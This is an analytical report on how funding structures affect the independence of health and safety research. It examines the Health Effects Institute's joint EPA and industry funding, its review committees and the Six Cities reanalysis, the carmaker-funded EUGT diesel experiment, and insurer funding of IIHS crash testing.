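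Two opposed vetoes are therefore much safer than one. However, they are likely to exclude people who have taken a strong public position on vehicle pollution, some of whom may know the most about it. A board without them will probably be trusted, but it might also be cautious about which questions it lets HEI take on.

### What outside reviewers found

When the US Congress asked its audit office, GAO, to look into HEI, the institute was six years old. GAO reported in June 1986 that HEI had taken on 49 projects at an estimated cost of $15 million. It had finished four and would probably issue reports on 28 more by late that year.

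GAO concluded that the research was of high quality and found no reason to stop funding it. Officials at the EPA and in the industry, which both funded HEI, told GAO that its work was credible and objective. Their praise counts for more than funders' praise usually would, because the two groups had spent years rejecting each other's evidence. However, few projects were complete, so they had not yet had many chances to disagree with a result.

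GAO pointed out that the EPA got two dollars' worth of research for every federal dollar, but that follows from splitting the bill evenly and would be true even if HEI's studies were expensive. In the summary of its report, GAO does not separately assess HEI's structure or whether it had reduced disputes, so the summary isn't good evidence that joint funding had made the two sides argue less.

The one criticism concerned relevance. The EPA considered at least 44% of HEI's research highly relevant to current regulation and policy, and GAO suggested that more open dialogue between the EPA and HEI could increase the number of relevant projects both agreed on. In 1993, by Keating's account, reviewers for the National Academy of Sciences found HEI's research to be of high quality but lacking in relevance and timeliness. They recommended that HEI develop a strategic plan, improve relations with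 its funders, find new funders outside the car industry, and relax its insistence on balanced funding.

Both reviews found HEI's distance from its funders more of a problem than its closeness to them, which is reassuring about its independence. Talking to funders more about what would be useful would reduce that distance and probably make the research more relevant, but it would also give funders more influence over the choice of questions. HEI later broadened its mission beyond vehicle pollution, enlarged its board and found additional funders.

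### How much each funder could take away

A funder that can't dictate results can still stop paying, and that threat grows with the funder's share of the budget. In 1986, half of HEI's core money came from the EPA and half from 24 vehicle and engine makers, so the average company supplied about 2%. HEI could manage if one company left in anger, but it would lose half its core budget if the EPA left.

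HEI had 25 funders in 1986, but by one standard measure its funding was as concentrated as if 3.8 funders had contributed equally. The measure is 1 divided by the sum of the squares of each funder's share. This calculation assumes that the companies paid equal amounts.

The companies probably did not pay equal amounts. HEI's accounts list industry contributions as a single sum and give no formula for dividing it among companies. If companies paid in proportion to their US sales, General Motors, which sold roughly 40% of the country's cars in the mid-1980s, would have supplied about 20% of HEI's core money, ten times the average company's share. Carmakers also talk to one another, and if they all left together, HEI would lose as much money as if the EPA left.

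The table compares 1986 with the year to June 2025, using the accounts in the Health Effects Institute's latest annual report. For 2025, "core money" means the EPA's grants for the air pollution programme plus all industry contributions. Some of the industry money may come from oil companies, which help pay for the institute's energy research, so the figures for the average vehicle maker are upper limits.

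| Funder | Share of core money, 1986 | Share of core money, 2025 | Share of all income, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average vehicle maker | 2% | 4% | 2% |
| All industry | 50% | 70% | 40% |
| EPA | 50% | 30% | 56% |

The EPA's share of core funding was 45% in the year to June 2024, so the balance changed quickly. The EPA still supplied more than half of HEI's total income in 2025, because it paid for most of the energy research through separate contracts. HEI therefore now depends more on industry for its research on vehicle exhaust and more on the government for its energy research.

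The number of companies may also have fallen. The Health Effects Institute's *HEI Sponsors* page lists 24 vehicle and engine makers, but the 2025 annual report lists 19, without Caterpillar, John Deere, Kia, Mazda and PACCAR. Industry contributed about $5.3 million in both 2024 and 2025, so any departures in that time had little effect on HEI's total industry funding.

HEI would struggle to cover the loss of a large funder from savings. In the year to June 2025 it spent $15.7 million and took in $13.3 million, its second consecutive deficit of more than $2 million. Its net assets fell from $10.6 million to $5.9 million over the two years. Donors had restricted the use of most of that, leaving about $2.1 million unrestricted, enough for roughly seven weeks of spending.

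### Renewal every five years

HEI's funders renew their support every five years, based on a new research plan. This protects HEI between renewals. A carmaker that objected to a study in the second year of a plan would have to break its commitment early, and the EPA would probably guess why. Five years is also long enough for HEI to choose, fund and often publish a study before the next renewal.

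At renewal the funders have much more power. They can offer less money without cancelling anything or giving a reason, and HEI knows years in advance when each renewal is due. An unwelcome report published just before a renewal could affect the next budget, while funders would have more than four years to forget one published just after. Even if HEI never suppressed a report, this risk might lead it to choose less contentious topics.

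The research plan is the funders' main opportunity to influence what HEI studies. HEI spent more than a year consulting its funders, other officials and companies, campaign groups and scientists on its plan for 2025 to 2030. HEI's committees make the final decisions on priorities, but the people writing the plan know that the funders will use it to decide whether to renew their funding.

HEI's plan includes research on how air quality will change "given the changing climate", but the description of the EPA grant that supports the plan refers to "meteorological drivers" instead. The topic seems to have survived, so the change in wording may only be tact towards an administration that dislikes talk of climate change. It would be more worrying if the research disappeared from HEI's calls for proposals.

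### The EPA's cuts since 2025

The latest renewal came at a bad time for pollution research. In the spring of 2025 the EPA cancelled many university research grants partway through because they no longer matched the administration's priorities. One of them funded a study of how extreme heat and air pollution together affect children's health in New York state, according to *EPA research cuts stoke fears over scientific independence* (Reilly, 2025). In July EPA head Lee Zeldin confirmed a plan to dissolve the agency's research office, which had employed more than 1,500 people the year before.

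The EPA still renewed HEI's funding, but at a lower level. According to HigherGov, a website that republishes federal spending data, the EPA awarded HEI a $15 million grant in September 2025, to run until August 2030. The previous grant, from April 2020 to March 2025, was for $25 million. The EPA's average contribution thus fell 40%, from $5 million a year to $3 million. In 1980 the EPA had agreed to pay the same amount each year, but consumer prices have risen nearly fourfold since then, so the money now buys about a quarter as much.

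The grant record dates from September 2025, so it shows what the EPA promised but not what it has paid since. It lists the whole $15 million as obligated, which means the government has legally committed it. This should protect the grant from later budget cuts, although the EPA could still try to terminate it, as it did with the university grants. HEI is still operating, and in November 2026 it was inviting applications for a three-year research award for early-career scientists, according to its page *HEI Energy Publishes Two Investigator Reports*. The award suggests that HEI expects to have money, but doesn't show that the EPA is providing it.

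The EPA's overall budget is under pressure too. Congress gave the agency $8.82 billion for 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Environmental Protection Agency FY2026 Appropriations* (2026). For 2027, the president proposed cutting this by 52%, the campaign group Environmental Defense Fund reports in *EPA Administrator Zeldin to Testify Before Congress*. In June, the House Appropriations Committee (2026) proposed a bill with a 20% cut. HEI's grant is a tiny part of the total and neither proposal settles its future, but an agency losing a fifth of its budget may look for grants to end.

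HEI's grant survived when so many others did not, possibly because the car industry wanted it to. The EPA's record of the grant lists "Protecting and bringing back American auto jobs" among its goals, along with clean air. This may be only a formality, since the EPA was using the same list of goals across the agency. But if industry support did save the grant, joint funding may lead an administration with little interest in pollution research to keep paying for a body that carmakers value, a benefit that HEI's founders may not have had in mind. It would also be a concern, because HEI's public money would depend partly on the goodwill of the companies it is supposed to balance.

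If the EPA stopped paying altogether, HEI's income would fall from $13.3 million to $5.9 million on the 2025 figures, and industry would supply 89% of what was left. HEI would have to end most of its energy research and start fewer studies of air pollution. Foundations and other outside donors could not easily fill the gap, since HEI received only about $480,000 from non-federal grants and contracts that year. The companies could fill it, but then HEI would no longer be jointly funded. Outsiders would have less reason to believe its results, even if its board and committees worked exactly as before.

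### When the regulator stops opposing the industry

Joint funding can also become a weaker safeguard while both sides keep paying. It relies on the EPA wanting evidence of harm taken seriously and the companies preferring to hear that their products are safe. Carmakers' interests are fairly constant, but the EPA's priorities can change when a new president changes its leadership.

In February 2026 the EPA announced what it called the largest deregulatory action in US history (*President Trump and Administrator Zeldin Deliver Single Largest Deregulatory Action*, 2026). It repealed the endangerment finding, the official conclusion that greenhouse gases threaten public health, which had been the legal basis for limiting those gases from vehicles. HEI mostly studies pollutants that people breathe in, so a proposal from July 2026 is closer to its work. Domonoske (2026) reports in *EPA proposes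 weakening heavy-duty truck pollution rules* that the agency wants to scale back and delay rules meant to keep trucks' pollution controls working as the vehicles age. It also wants to end the requirement that engines lose power when those controls fail. The EPA estimates that the changes would save the trucking industry $4,130 to $6,152 per affected diesel engine.

Trucking groups welcomed the proposal and environmental groups denounced it. The truck operators who would save money do not fund HEI, and an engine maker that has already invested in cleaner technology might not want looser rules. Even so, the EPA and the vehicle industry are much less opposed to each other than they were in 1980.

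This could affect HEI without anyone interfering in a study. Of the 100 board candidates in the example, the EPA might stop rejecting the 20 who are friendliest to industry and start rejecting some whom the carmakers also dislike. Both vetoes would then remove the same kind of candidate. The EPA might also ask for less research on truck exhaust in the next plan, and the companies would have no reason to object. Nothing suggests that either has happened. HEI's current board members were approved under earlier arrangements, and the plan for 2025 to 2030 still gives priority to vehicles. But a safeguard that relies on the funders' disagreement is weakest when they agree, and HEI's accounts would still look normal at those times.

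A third core funder with different interests, such as a state regulator or a group of foundations, would make HEI less dependent on who runs the EPA. The 1993 reviewers' advice to look for more funders and worry less about exact balance seems better now than it may have then. But each extra funder would need some say over the plan, and three parties would probably find it harder than two to agree on a board.

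### EUGT: carmakers without a public co-funder

German carmakers funded similar research with no regulator involved. Volkswagen, Daimler, BMW and the parts maker Bosch founded EUGT, a European association for research on transport, the environment and health, in 2007. Bosch later left, and the three carmakers, all of which sold diesel cars, funded it jointly.

In January 2018 the *New York Times* reported on an experiment that EUGT had commissioned from the Lovelace Respiratory Research Institute in Albuquerque, New Mexico. In 2014, researchers there put ten monkeys in airtight chambers and showed them cartoons while they breathed diluted exhaust from a diesel Volkswagen Beetle. The researchers used exhaust from an older Ford pickup truck for comparison. The World Health Organization's cancer agency had classified diesel exhaust as a cause of cancer two years earlier, and the carmakers wanted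 evidence that modern diesel was clean.

The Beetle contained software that reduced its emissions during laboratory tests, the same cheating device that Volkswagen admitted in 2015 to using. The Lovelace scientists said they had not known about it. Even a perfectly run experiment would have taught them little about what the car emitted on the road. EUGT never published the results, and the carmakers dissolved it in 2017. After the report came out, there was public outrage in Germany, the companies condemned the experiment, and Volkswagen suspended its chief lobbyist.

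EUGT had one of the usual safeguards, since Daimler said that a committee of scientists from universities and research institutes had overseen its work. But the carmakers had founded the association and provided all its money, and no funder had an interest in finding fault with them.

A public co-funder might not have discovered the software, since the EPA had approved Volkswagen's diesel cars for sale for years without noticing it. But a regulator would have had good reason to object to the rest of the design. Comparing a new car with an old truck can show that diesel engines have improved, but not that the new ones are safe. A regulator that had paid for half the experiment would also have expected to see the results.

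## Separating priorities from study selection and review

The Health Effects Institute (HEI) lets its funders help decide what to study, but does not let them choose the scientists or judge the results. It leaves those decisions mainly to two committees of scientists. The research committee selects and supervises studies, and the review committee examines the finished work.

### From a priority to a published report

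Pollution near ports is one of the topics in the Health Effects Institute's (HEI) plan for 2025 to 2030. A hypothetical HEI-funded study of whether exhaust from trucks at a freight port gives local children asthma would go through six stages.

| Stage | Who decides | What funders may do | What funders may not do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-year plan | Research committee sets priorities, board approves the plan | Suggest topics, comment on drafts | Make the final choice |
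| Call for applications | Research committee | Comment on the draft call | Apply for the money |
| Selection | Outside experts score, research committee recommends, board approves | Nothing | Pick scientists who suit them |
| The study itself | Research committee | Lend an expert for a site visit, if HEI asks | Direct the work |
| Review | Review committee | Nothing, for an ordinary study | Soften the conclusions |
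| Publication | Review committee approves the report, board approves the process | Read the report | Bury it |

The port study would begin as a topic in the five-year plan. HEI's staff started collecting ideas for the current plan in spring 2023, consulted funders and others over the following months, and presented a draft at the annual conference in April 2024. The board approved the final version in March 2025. In choosing topics, HEI considers how much scientists already know, how much the topic matters for public health, and whether it is relevant to upcoming regulations or new technologies. It also asks whether anyone else is working on the topic and whether HEI is likely to learn something useful.

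The research committee then writes a call for applications, and funders can comment on a draft. A truck maker might suggest that applicants also measure pollution from ships and trains. This would be sensible, since ports have all three, but it might also make it harder to show that trucks are to blame. The committee can ignore the suggestion, but someone who reads only the final call can't tell whether it did.

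At the Health Effects Institute (HEI), outside experts score the applications, and the research committee chooses among the best ones. According to its *Conflict of Interest Policies*, HEI tries to avoid reviewers who work at an applicant's institution or have collaborated with an applicant in the past three years. Committee members with a conflict leave the room and do not vote. HEI strongly discourages committee members from applying for its funding but does not forbid it. The board, which gives final approval, generally defers to the committee on the science and focuses more on whether the process was sound.

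Funders cannot apply, review applications or vote on them, which is HEI's main protection against industrial selection. A truck maker might prefer a method that tends to miss asthma, but it could not reward the teams that use it.

The winning team still has to negotiate the details of its project. HEI Energy's *Investigator Commitments* (2020) sets out the terms in HEI's programme on energy production. The research committee can ask a team to drop parts of a project, or to test pollution levels closer to those people breathe. The team then gets a contract, usually for one year, which HEI Energy renews if the work is going well. HEI gives these powers to scientists who do not work for any funder. A company that held them could remove the most worrying measurement from a study, or end the study after a bad first year.

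The EPA, one of the funders, does have a veto at this point over studies of people that it helps to fund. Its rules require it to approve the ethics paperwork for these studies, and HEI Energy will not sign a contract until it has that approval in writing. The rule is meant to protect participants, and nothing suggests that the EPA has used it to block an unwelcome study. But it is an exception to HEI's general statement that funders play no part in selecting or overseeing research. A slow approval could also delay a study without anyone having to object to it.

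During a study, the team reports to the research committee every few months. Outside auditors check studies that involve people or that regulators are likely to use, although HEI Energy keeps the auditors' reports confidential. Scientists may also visit the laboratory, and HEI may include a funder's employee who has the best expertise for some part of the study. For example, an engineer from a truck company might notice that a test engine was running badly, but would also get an early look at the work.

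When the researchers submit their final report, the research committee's involvement ends and the review committee takes over. Outside experts comment on the report, and the review committee can ask for the underlying data or for more analysis. The researchers revise the report, and the review committee decides whether to approve it, then writes a commentary on the study's strengths and weaknesses. The researchers can respond to the commentary before HEI publishes it alongside their report.

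### Why the committee that chose a study does not judge it

By the time the port study is finished, the research committee has picked the team, helped shape the design and renewed the contract, perhaps several times. If the measurements are useless, that reflects badly on the committee too, so its members might judge the study too leniently without realising it. The review committee has no earlier decision to defend. According to the Health Effects Institute's page *HEI's Research and Review Processes*, this separation allows HEI to guide research and provide credible peer review of it.

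The separation also makes it harder for a funder to get a misleading study through. Suppose a biased design has a 20% chance of getting past any one committee. If two committees judge it independently, the chance that it gets past both is 4%. If the same people judge it twice and don't change their minds, the chance is still 20%.

HEI's two committees are not fully independent of each other, because the same board appoints both and the same scientific staff work with both. If the board favoured cautious scientists, for example, both committees would probably be cautious. If each committee had a 20% chance of making a particular error, the chance of both making it would be somewhere between 4%, if they were independent, and 20%, if they always made it together.

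Many funders rely on academic journals to review their studies, but HEI runs its own reviews. Greenbaum told Congress in 2012 that the quality of journals' peer review varied considerably. At least two biostatisticians take part in each HEI review. They consider any sign of harm alongside everything else the researchers tested, because a study of ten pollutants and ten diseases makes 100 comparisons, and a few will probably look alarming by chance.

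### Why every result has to come out

HEI requires the researchers it funds to write a report of everything they found, whether or not they found harm. One reason is publication bias, the tendency of journals to prefer studies that find an effect.

Suppose 20 teams study a harmless pollutant, and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm. The chance that at least one team reports harm is about 64%. If journals publish that study and the other teams don't publish theirs, readers will see only evidence of harm. A company that controlled publication could do the opposite and release only the studies that found no harm.

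A duty to publish everything therefore gives both of HEI's main funders some protection, the vehicle makers from false alarms and the EPA from suppressed evidence of harm. This may be why they could agree on the rule when they agreed on little else.

The Health Effects Institute (HEI) has also published corrections to its own work. In 2002, researchers at Johns Hopkins University and Health Canada found problems in a statistical model that most studies of daily pollution and deaths had used, including a large HEI study of US cities. HEI published revised analyses, which gave smaller estimates of the harm.

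The main drawback of this system is that it is slow. In its plan for 2025 to 2030, the Health Effects Institute expected to have published 26 reports in the five years to March 2025. Another 12 were in review, not counting the energy programme, which had not yet published any. If reports move through review at a steady pace, each spends roughly two years or a little more there. This rough estimate helps explain why outside reviewers complained in 1993 that HEI's research was not timely enough.

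Researchers can publish in journals without waiting for HEI. In the energy programme, they must send HEI a copy of any manuscript when they submit it, and HEI discourages them from publicising results before scientific review. Across HEI's main programme, 19 recent reports led to 140 journal articles. The full reports are still valuable because a journal article might leave out null results.

### No policy positions

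HEI has never recommended policies, because its board does not want later results to look like support for an earlier position. If the port study found that truck exhaust caused asthma, HEI would publish the finding but not say the government should restrict trucks.

The ban on policy recommendations probably also reduces pressure from the funders. If HEI recommended emission limits, carmakers and the EPA would have much more reason to lobby it before each recommendation. Funders that disagree about regulation would also find it harder to jointly fund a campaign than a study of asthma.

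The ban prevents HEI from taking a position on policy when its knowledge might be most useful. If the evidence of harm is strong, this helps those who oppose action. HEI Energy's staff and some of its researchers have briefed industry and state legislative officials about the distance between oil and gas wells and homes. HEI can tell legislators what pollution people are likely to breathe at a given distance, but it can't recommend one. When the EPA proposed weaker truck pollution rules in July 2026, HEI could contribute evidence but could not oppose the proposal.

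Greenbaum accepted that HEI would have failed if nobody used its work to make smarter decisions. The ban rests on the expectation that officials will take evidence more seriously from a body that doesn't campaign. The insurer-funded IIHS, by contrast, openly argues for safety policies. HEI's approach makes more sense for a body whose funders are on opposite sides of the regulations it would comment on.

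### The Six Cities reanalysis

The best-known test of HEI's methods involved two studies that HEI had not funded. In 1993, Douglas Dockery and colleagues published the Harvard Six Cities Study, which followed 8,111 adults in the northeastern and midwestern United States for 14 to 16 years. Death rates were 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted one. In 1995, Arden Pope and colleagues published a study of 552,138 adults whom the American Cancer Society (ACS) had recruited across the country. Death rates in that study were 17% higher in the most polluted cities than in the least polluted ones.

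Both studies linked deaths to fine particles, which are less than 2.5 micrometres across. The argument over the studies became much fiercer in 1997, when the EPA relied partly on them to set new national limits for these particles. Critics said smoking or lack of exercise might explain some of the deaths. They also pointed out that the researchers had only a few years of pollution measurements, which might not represent people's lifetime exposure.

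People from industry, members of Congress and other scientists wanted to check the original data. They pressed the EPA, which pressed Harvard and the ACS. But the researchers had promised participants confidentiality, and some argued that the data were the researchers' intellectual property. In April 1997 Harvard asked HEI to organise an independent reanalysis and offered it the data, and the ACS later asked to be included.

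The Health Effects Institute's *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study and the American Cancer Society* (2000) describes how HEI chose the reanalysis team. HEI's board appointed a panel of nine experts, none of whom had worked on either study. The panel invited applications and received 13. It checked the applicants for conflicts of interest on both sides, such as research done to support a position on the new limits, close collaboration with the original researchers, or authorship of part of the EPA's own assessment. The panel recommended a Canadian team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa, and HEI's board approved the choice.

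Industry had more say here than it would in an ordinary HEI study. Technical experts from industry, government, universities and campaign groups sat on an advisory board that commented on the analysis plan and on early progress. The panel still made the decisions. People on all sides could see the plan before anyone knew the results, which made it harder for those who disliked the results to complain about the methods afterwards.

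In March 1998 everyone involved signed an agreement on access to the data. The original researchers kept ownership of their data, and Krewski's team agreed to use it in a secure computing facility and to return or dispose of all copies at the end. HEI's reviewers could see the new data under confidentiality agreements. Nobody could share the original data without the original researchers' written consent. Those researchers answered technical questions and could publish comments on the results, but they did not take part in the reanalysis.

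Krewski's team first audited a sample of the data and repeated the original calculations. The table gives the results as relative risks, so 1.26 means the death rate was 26% higher in the most polluted city.

| Study | Difference in fine particles between most and least polluted cities | Original relative risk | Recalculated relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six Cities | 18.6 micrograms per cubic metre | 1.26 | 1.28 |
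| ACS | 24.5 micrograms per cubic metre | 1.17 | 1.18 |

The auditors found a few errors, such as people the original researchers had wrongly excluded, but correcting these errors made little difference. They could not audit the ACS study's pollution data, so the team built a new dataset from historical records and got essentially the same results.

Both studies linked particles to deaths, but their estimates of the link's strength differed. If risk rises by the same proportion with each extra microgram, the recalculated figures imply that an increase of 10 micrograms per cubic metre is associated with a death rate about 14% higher in the Six Cities study and 7% higher in the ACS study.

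The team then tried many other ways of analysing the data. Adding information on exercise, lung function and marital status made no material difference. Some other changes did matter:

- The link between particles and deaths tended to be stronger among people who had not finished high school.
- In the Six Cities study, the link became much weaker when the team allowed for the fall in pollution over the years, though it remained statistically significant.
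- In the ACS study, sulphur dioxide, a gas that comes mainly from burning coal, was also linked to deaths. When the team included it in the analysis, the link with particles weakened.
- The link also weakened when the team allowed for similarities between neighbouring cities. Nearby cities often share weather, industries and ways of life, so they provide less independent evidence than the same number of cities scattered at random.

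A separate panel, led by Millicent Higgins of the University of Michigan, reviewed this work for HEI. It warned that the adjustment for neighbouring cities might have removed part of the real effect of fine particles, because they spread over whole regions. It also said that no single study of this kind could establish that pollution caused the deaths. The panel agreed with Krewski's team that more than one pollutant might be responsible.

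The reanalysis provided strong evidence against the charge that the original numbers were wrong. It could not rule out that an unmeasured factor explained the deaths, because Krewski's team studied the same people as the original researchers.

### Why the dispute over the data continued

Krewski's team showed that independent scientists could get the same results from the same data. But many critics wanted anyone to be able to try to reproduce them, which the access agreement ruled out. The stakes also stayed high because the EPA continued to use research on fine particles to justify expensive regulations.

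In 2018 the EPA proposed to restrict its use of studies whose underlying data were not available to outsiders. It completed the rule in January 2021, and a federal court threw it out less than a month later. The American Lung Association's comments on the proposal cited a 1996 memo from a tobacco industry archive, in which a lawyer suggested imposing new procedural requirements on the EPA's science to help the tobacco industry. The memo is a good reason to be suspicious of some people who have demanded open data, but it doesn't show that the demand is wrong.

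The free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Modernizing EPA Science Policies* stresses transparency and reproducibility, and rejects the idea that any study in a peer-reviewed journal counts as science. It proposes changes to how the EPA funds, assesses and uses air pollution epidemiology.

The reanalysis gives some support to both sides. Outsiders with access to the data found things that the original researchers had not reported, including the role of sulphur dioxide, without making anyone's health records public. For studies like these, giving the data to a team that both sides accept seems better than either full secrecy or full release. But this approach is slow, and more than three years passed between Harvard's request and HEI's report. It also works only if people trust whoever picks the team.

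### Results that industry might not like

If HEI's rules work, it should sometimes publish findings that its industry funders dislike. The reanalysis may be an example, since people from industry had helped to force it and it largely upheld the studies they doubted. But its finding on sulphur dioxide implicated power plants more than cars, so it did not reflect badly on carmakers.

In 2009 HEI published a longer analysis of the ACS data. It confirmed the risk from fine particles and suggested that they might cause many more deaths from heart disease than scientists had thought (DieselNet, *New HEI study confirms health risks from particle pollution*, 2009). The funders of HEI's energy programme include ExxonMobil, ConocoPhillips and Halliburton, according to HEI Energy's *Sponsors*. More recently, one of the programme's teams found signs of occasional groundwater contamination in western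 Pennsylvania, near some gas wells and areas with difficult geology, so HEI began follow-up research in 2024 to test the water there.

It is hard to find a clear case of a company publicly attacking an HEI study, or cutting its funding for HEI because of one. This may be because companies accept HEI's results, but they may also complain in private, or HEI may avoid the studies most likely to anger them.

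Carmakers have disputed the wider science. When the EPA moved to relax rules for cars under Scott Pruitt, who led the agency in 2017 and 2018, their trade association used industry-funded research to cast doubt on the link between air pollution and diseases such as asthma, according to E&E News' *EPA advisers got oil funding for studies against car rule*. Some of the association's members were also funding HEI. Companies that fund a credible research body can evidently still reject what scientists find and look for different evidence elsewhere.

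Findings of harm are not always bad for business, since a company that already sells a cleaner engine may benefit from evidence against dirtier ones. In *Science (and Engineering!) in Action* (2023), John Wall, a retired chief technical officer of the engine maker Cummins, described an "effective partnership" between industry and HEI. He was speaking at HEI's own conference, so praise was to be expected. But he also quoted a statement from the World Health Organization's cancer agency that standards drive new technology, which in turn makes stricter standards possible.

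### What funders can still influence

HEI's safeguards are much weaker before the call for applications than after it, because funders help shape the plan and base their renewals on it. HEI's committees make the final decision on priorities, but the EPA's description of its latest grant, republished by HigherGov, emphasizes the funders' role. It says the main objective is research on needs "identified by HEI's public and private sponsors" in the plan, although it also mentions consultation with others.

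Under the EPA grant, HEI expects to issue one call a year for five years, with each call leading to four to eight studies. A funder that got HEI to replace one call with another when setting priorities would therefore redirect about a fifth of the research.

HEI also allows current employees of its funders to join some advisory committees, because these committees have no role in selecting, overseeing or reviewing studies. It is setting up one such committee, on emerging technologies, to help it decide which new engines and fuels deserve study. Engineers at car companies probably know better than anyone what their employers will be selling in ten years, but they also have a stake in which of those products HEI examines.

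In another exception, HEI lets people associated with its funders act as outside reviewers of its special reports if they have unique expertise. Special reports generally review the literature on a subject or evaluate important work by other scientists. The outside reviewers can only comment, but these reports often matter more to regulators than any single study. HEI's 2022 report on traffic pollution, for example, drew on more than 350 studies.

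Funders sometimes control access to data and sites as well. Several oil and gas companies gave HEI Energy's researchers data and let them use monitoring sites. Some of the research might have been impossible without this help. But a company that chooses which sites to open can pick the cleanest ones, and the review committee might not be able to tell.

HEI argues in its defence that research should be useful to decision-makers, and that it can't be useful unless HEI asks them what they need. The 1993 reviewers' complaint about relevance supports this view. Greenbaum presented the renewal of the plan and the funding every five years as a chance to "refresh, and refocus" the research. That would concern critics such as Lisa Bero, who wants independent people to control the whole research cycle.

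Some evidence suggests that HEI's funders have not kept it away from awkward subjects. HEI paid for three large studies of people exposed to low levels of pollution, covering 68 million Americans, 8 million Canadians and 25 million Europeans. Evidence of harm at those levels would strengthen the case for tighter limits, which carmakers had little reason to want. But the subjects HEI has studied can't show whether its funders talked it out of studying others. HEI could make this easier to judge by publishing each funder's suggestions and comments on draft calls, along with what the committee did about them.

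## Funders who gain from safety: insurers and the IIHS

Insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) and can profit from its findings, because safer cars mean fewer claims to pay. This differs from the Health Effects Institute (HEI), which takes money from companies that may dislike its findings. The carmakers whose products do badly in IIHS tests have no seats on the IIHS board.

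### What insurers get for their money

*Lives saved through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety’s crashworthiness ratings program* (Schumacher, Teoh and Nolan, 2026), written by IIHS employees, estimates that the institute's crash tests saved 48,352 lives between 1999 and 2024. It also reports that IIHS's members have contributed about $600 million over the years. If both figures are right, members paid about $12,400 for each death prevented. An insurer can easily pay more than that after one fatal crash, and safer cars also prevent injuries, so the research could have paid for itself even if it saved far fewer lives.

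An insurer would benefit from safer cars even if it let its competitors pay for the research. IIHS therefore offers members-only benefits, such as detailed claims data and software that identifies a car's features from its serial number. Members can also put their own logos on IIHS's videos. This seems to work, since IIHS says its members write 94% of US premiums for private car liability insurance.

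Competition between insurers is a more serious problem for the theory. When claims fall, insurers have to cut their prices to keep customers, so drivers eventually get much of the saving. An insurer that keeps 5% of its premiums as profit makes $5 on a $100 policy but only $4 on an $80 one. Insurers gain from fewer crashes mainly before premiums adjust. But they always gain from knowing which cars are riskier, because an insurer that misjudges this will undercharge some customers and lose others to rivals.

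### From grants to crash tests

Associations representing more than 500 insurers founded IIHS in 1959. At first it passed the insurers' money on to other safety organisations. In 1969 its board voted to turn it into a research body, and William Haddon, a doctor who had been the first federal highway safety chief, became its president.

Road safety experts had concentrated on preventing crashes. Haddon was also interested in what happened to people during and after a crash, and in how better cars and roads could protect them. This approach gave carmakers some responsibility for injuries that they might otherwise have blamed on bad drivers. A body that depended on carmakers' money might have been slower to adopt it.

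In 1972 IIHS set up an affiliate, the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), to analyse insurers' claims. For each vehicle model, HLDI calculates how often owners make a claim and how much the claims cost, across six types of cover, including collision damage, injuries and theft. Dents and minor injuries are much more common than deaths, so claims can reveal a difference between two models before fatality records do.

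One of HLDI's first findings was that small cars had higher collision losses than large ones, though most people had assumed the opposite. It later found that collision losses were 15% to 17% lower for cars with electronic stability control, which helps drivers avoid skidding. Claims data have weaknesses, since drivers who pay for their own repairs don't appear in them, and cautious people may prefer certain models. But HLDI has used them to reach some unwelcome conclusions, including that state bans on texting and handheld phone use by drivers had not reduced crashes.

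### A board made up of funders

In February 2026, IIHS had 35 board members. According to the list in IIHS (2026), 34 worked for insurers or insurance associations, and the other was IIHS's president, David Harkey. HEI's rule against affiliation with funders would exclude all 34.

IIHS's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2020 counts 30 of its 31 directors as "independent". On this form, the word broadly means that a director doesn't receive a salary from the organisation or have significant financial dealings with it, so an executive whose employer funds IIHS can still qualify.

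IIHS's researchers choose crash tests by looking for the kinds of crash that kill or injure the most people. However, the board's executive committee sets the pay of IIHS's senior officers, and the 1969 vote shows that the board can change the organisation's purpose. The funders make up the board, so the research is protected mainly because the funders usually want the same thing as the public.

In 2020, dues brought in $25.3 million of IIHS's $27.8 million in revenue. Dues are proportional to premiums, so a company with 10% of the members' premiums would have paid about $2.5 million. IIHS also received $756,000 in "test vehicle reimbursements" and $251,000 for headlight testing. The filing doesn't list the payers, but they were probably carmakers. If so, IIHS's claim that insurers support it entirely isn't strictly true, though these payments made up less than 4% of revenue.

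IIHS has grown since then. Intellispect's *Insurance Institute For Highway Safety*, which republishes tax data, gives IIHS's 2023 revenue as $36.3 million. HLDI took in $5.2 million in 2024, according to ProPublica's *Highway Loss Data Institute*, but adding the two would count some money twice. In 2020 IIHS spent $4,297,917 on HLDI, and HLDI reported the same amount as programme income.

### The small-overlap test

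By 2012 nearly all new cars did well in IIHS's original frontal crash test, in which 40% of the car's width hits a barrier. People were still dying in frontal crashes, so IIHS studied crashes that had killed or seriously injured drivers of cars with good ratings. About a quarter of these were "small overlap" crashes, in which only the front corner hits something, such as a tree or another car. The car's main front structure often misses the object, so the impact goes into the wheel and the area around the driver's feet.

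IIHS designed a test to imitate this. A car hits a rigid barrier at 40 mph with 25% of its front end, on the driver's side. A dummy the size of an average man sits in the driver's seat. IIHS rates the car as good, acceptable, marginal or poor, based on how far the structure collapses inwards, the forces on the dummy, and how well the seat belt and airbags control the dummy's movement.

In the first results, only three of 11 luxury and near-luxury cars earned a good or acceptable rating, Claims Journal (2012) reported. The Mercedes-Benz C-Class and Audi A4 were among the four rated poor. Insurers had little reason to mind, but a research body that depended on funding from Mercedes-Benz and Audi would have found these results much harder to publish.

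Carmakers responded quickly. Thirteen of them had changed the structure of 97 vehicles by June 2016, and nearly three quarters of those then earned a good rating. But IIHS had been testing only the driver's side, and its engineers wondered whether passengers were getting the same protection.

*Small overlap gap* (IIHS, 2016) reports passenger-side crash tests of seven small SUVs that had good driver-side ratings. Only the Hyundai Tucson would have earned a good rating on the passenger side. Three would have been rated acceptable, two marginal and one, the Toyota RAV4, poor. The RAV4's structure collapsed inwards up to 13 inches further on the passenger side than on the driver side. With their bumper covers removed, the RAV4 and the Nissan Rogue looked different on the two sides. Others looked the same on both sides but still performed differently, so inspecting them would not have revealed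 the difference.

IIHS was partly to blame, because it had encouraged carmakers to fix the driver's side first if that let them improve more vehicles sooner. Two of the SUVs, including the RAV4, did well when IIHS ran the older 40% test on the passenger's side. Many models are sold worldwide, and countries that drive on the left run that test on the other side of the car. But only IIHS ran the small-overlap test, so carmakers had less incentive to strengthen both sides for it.

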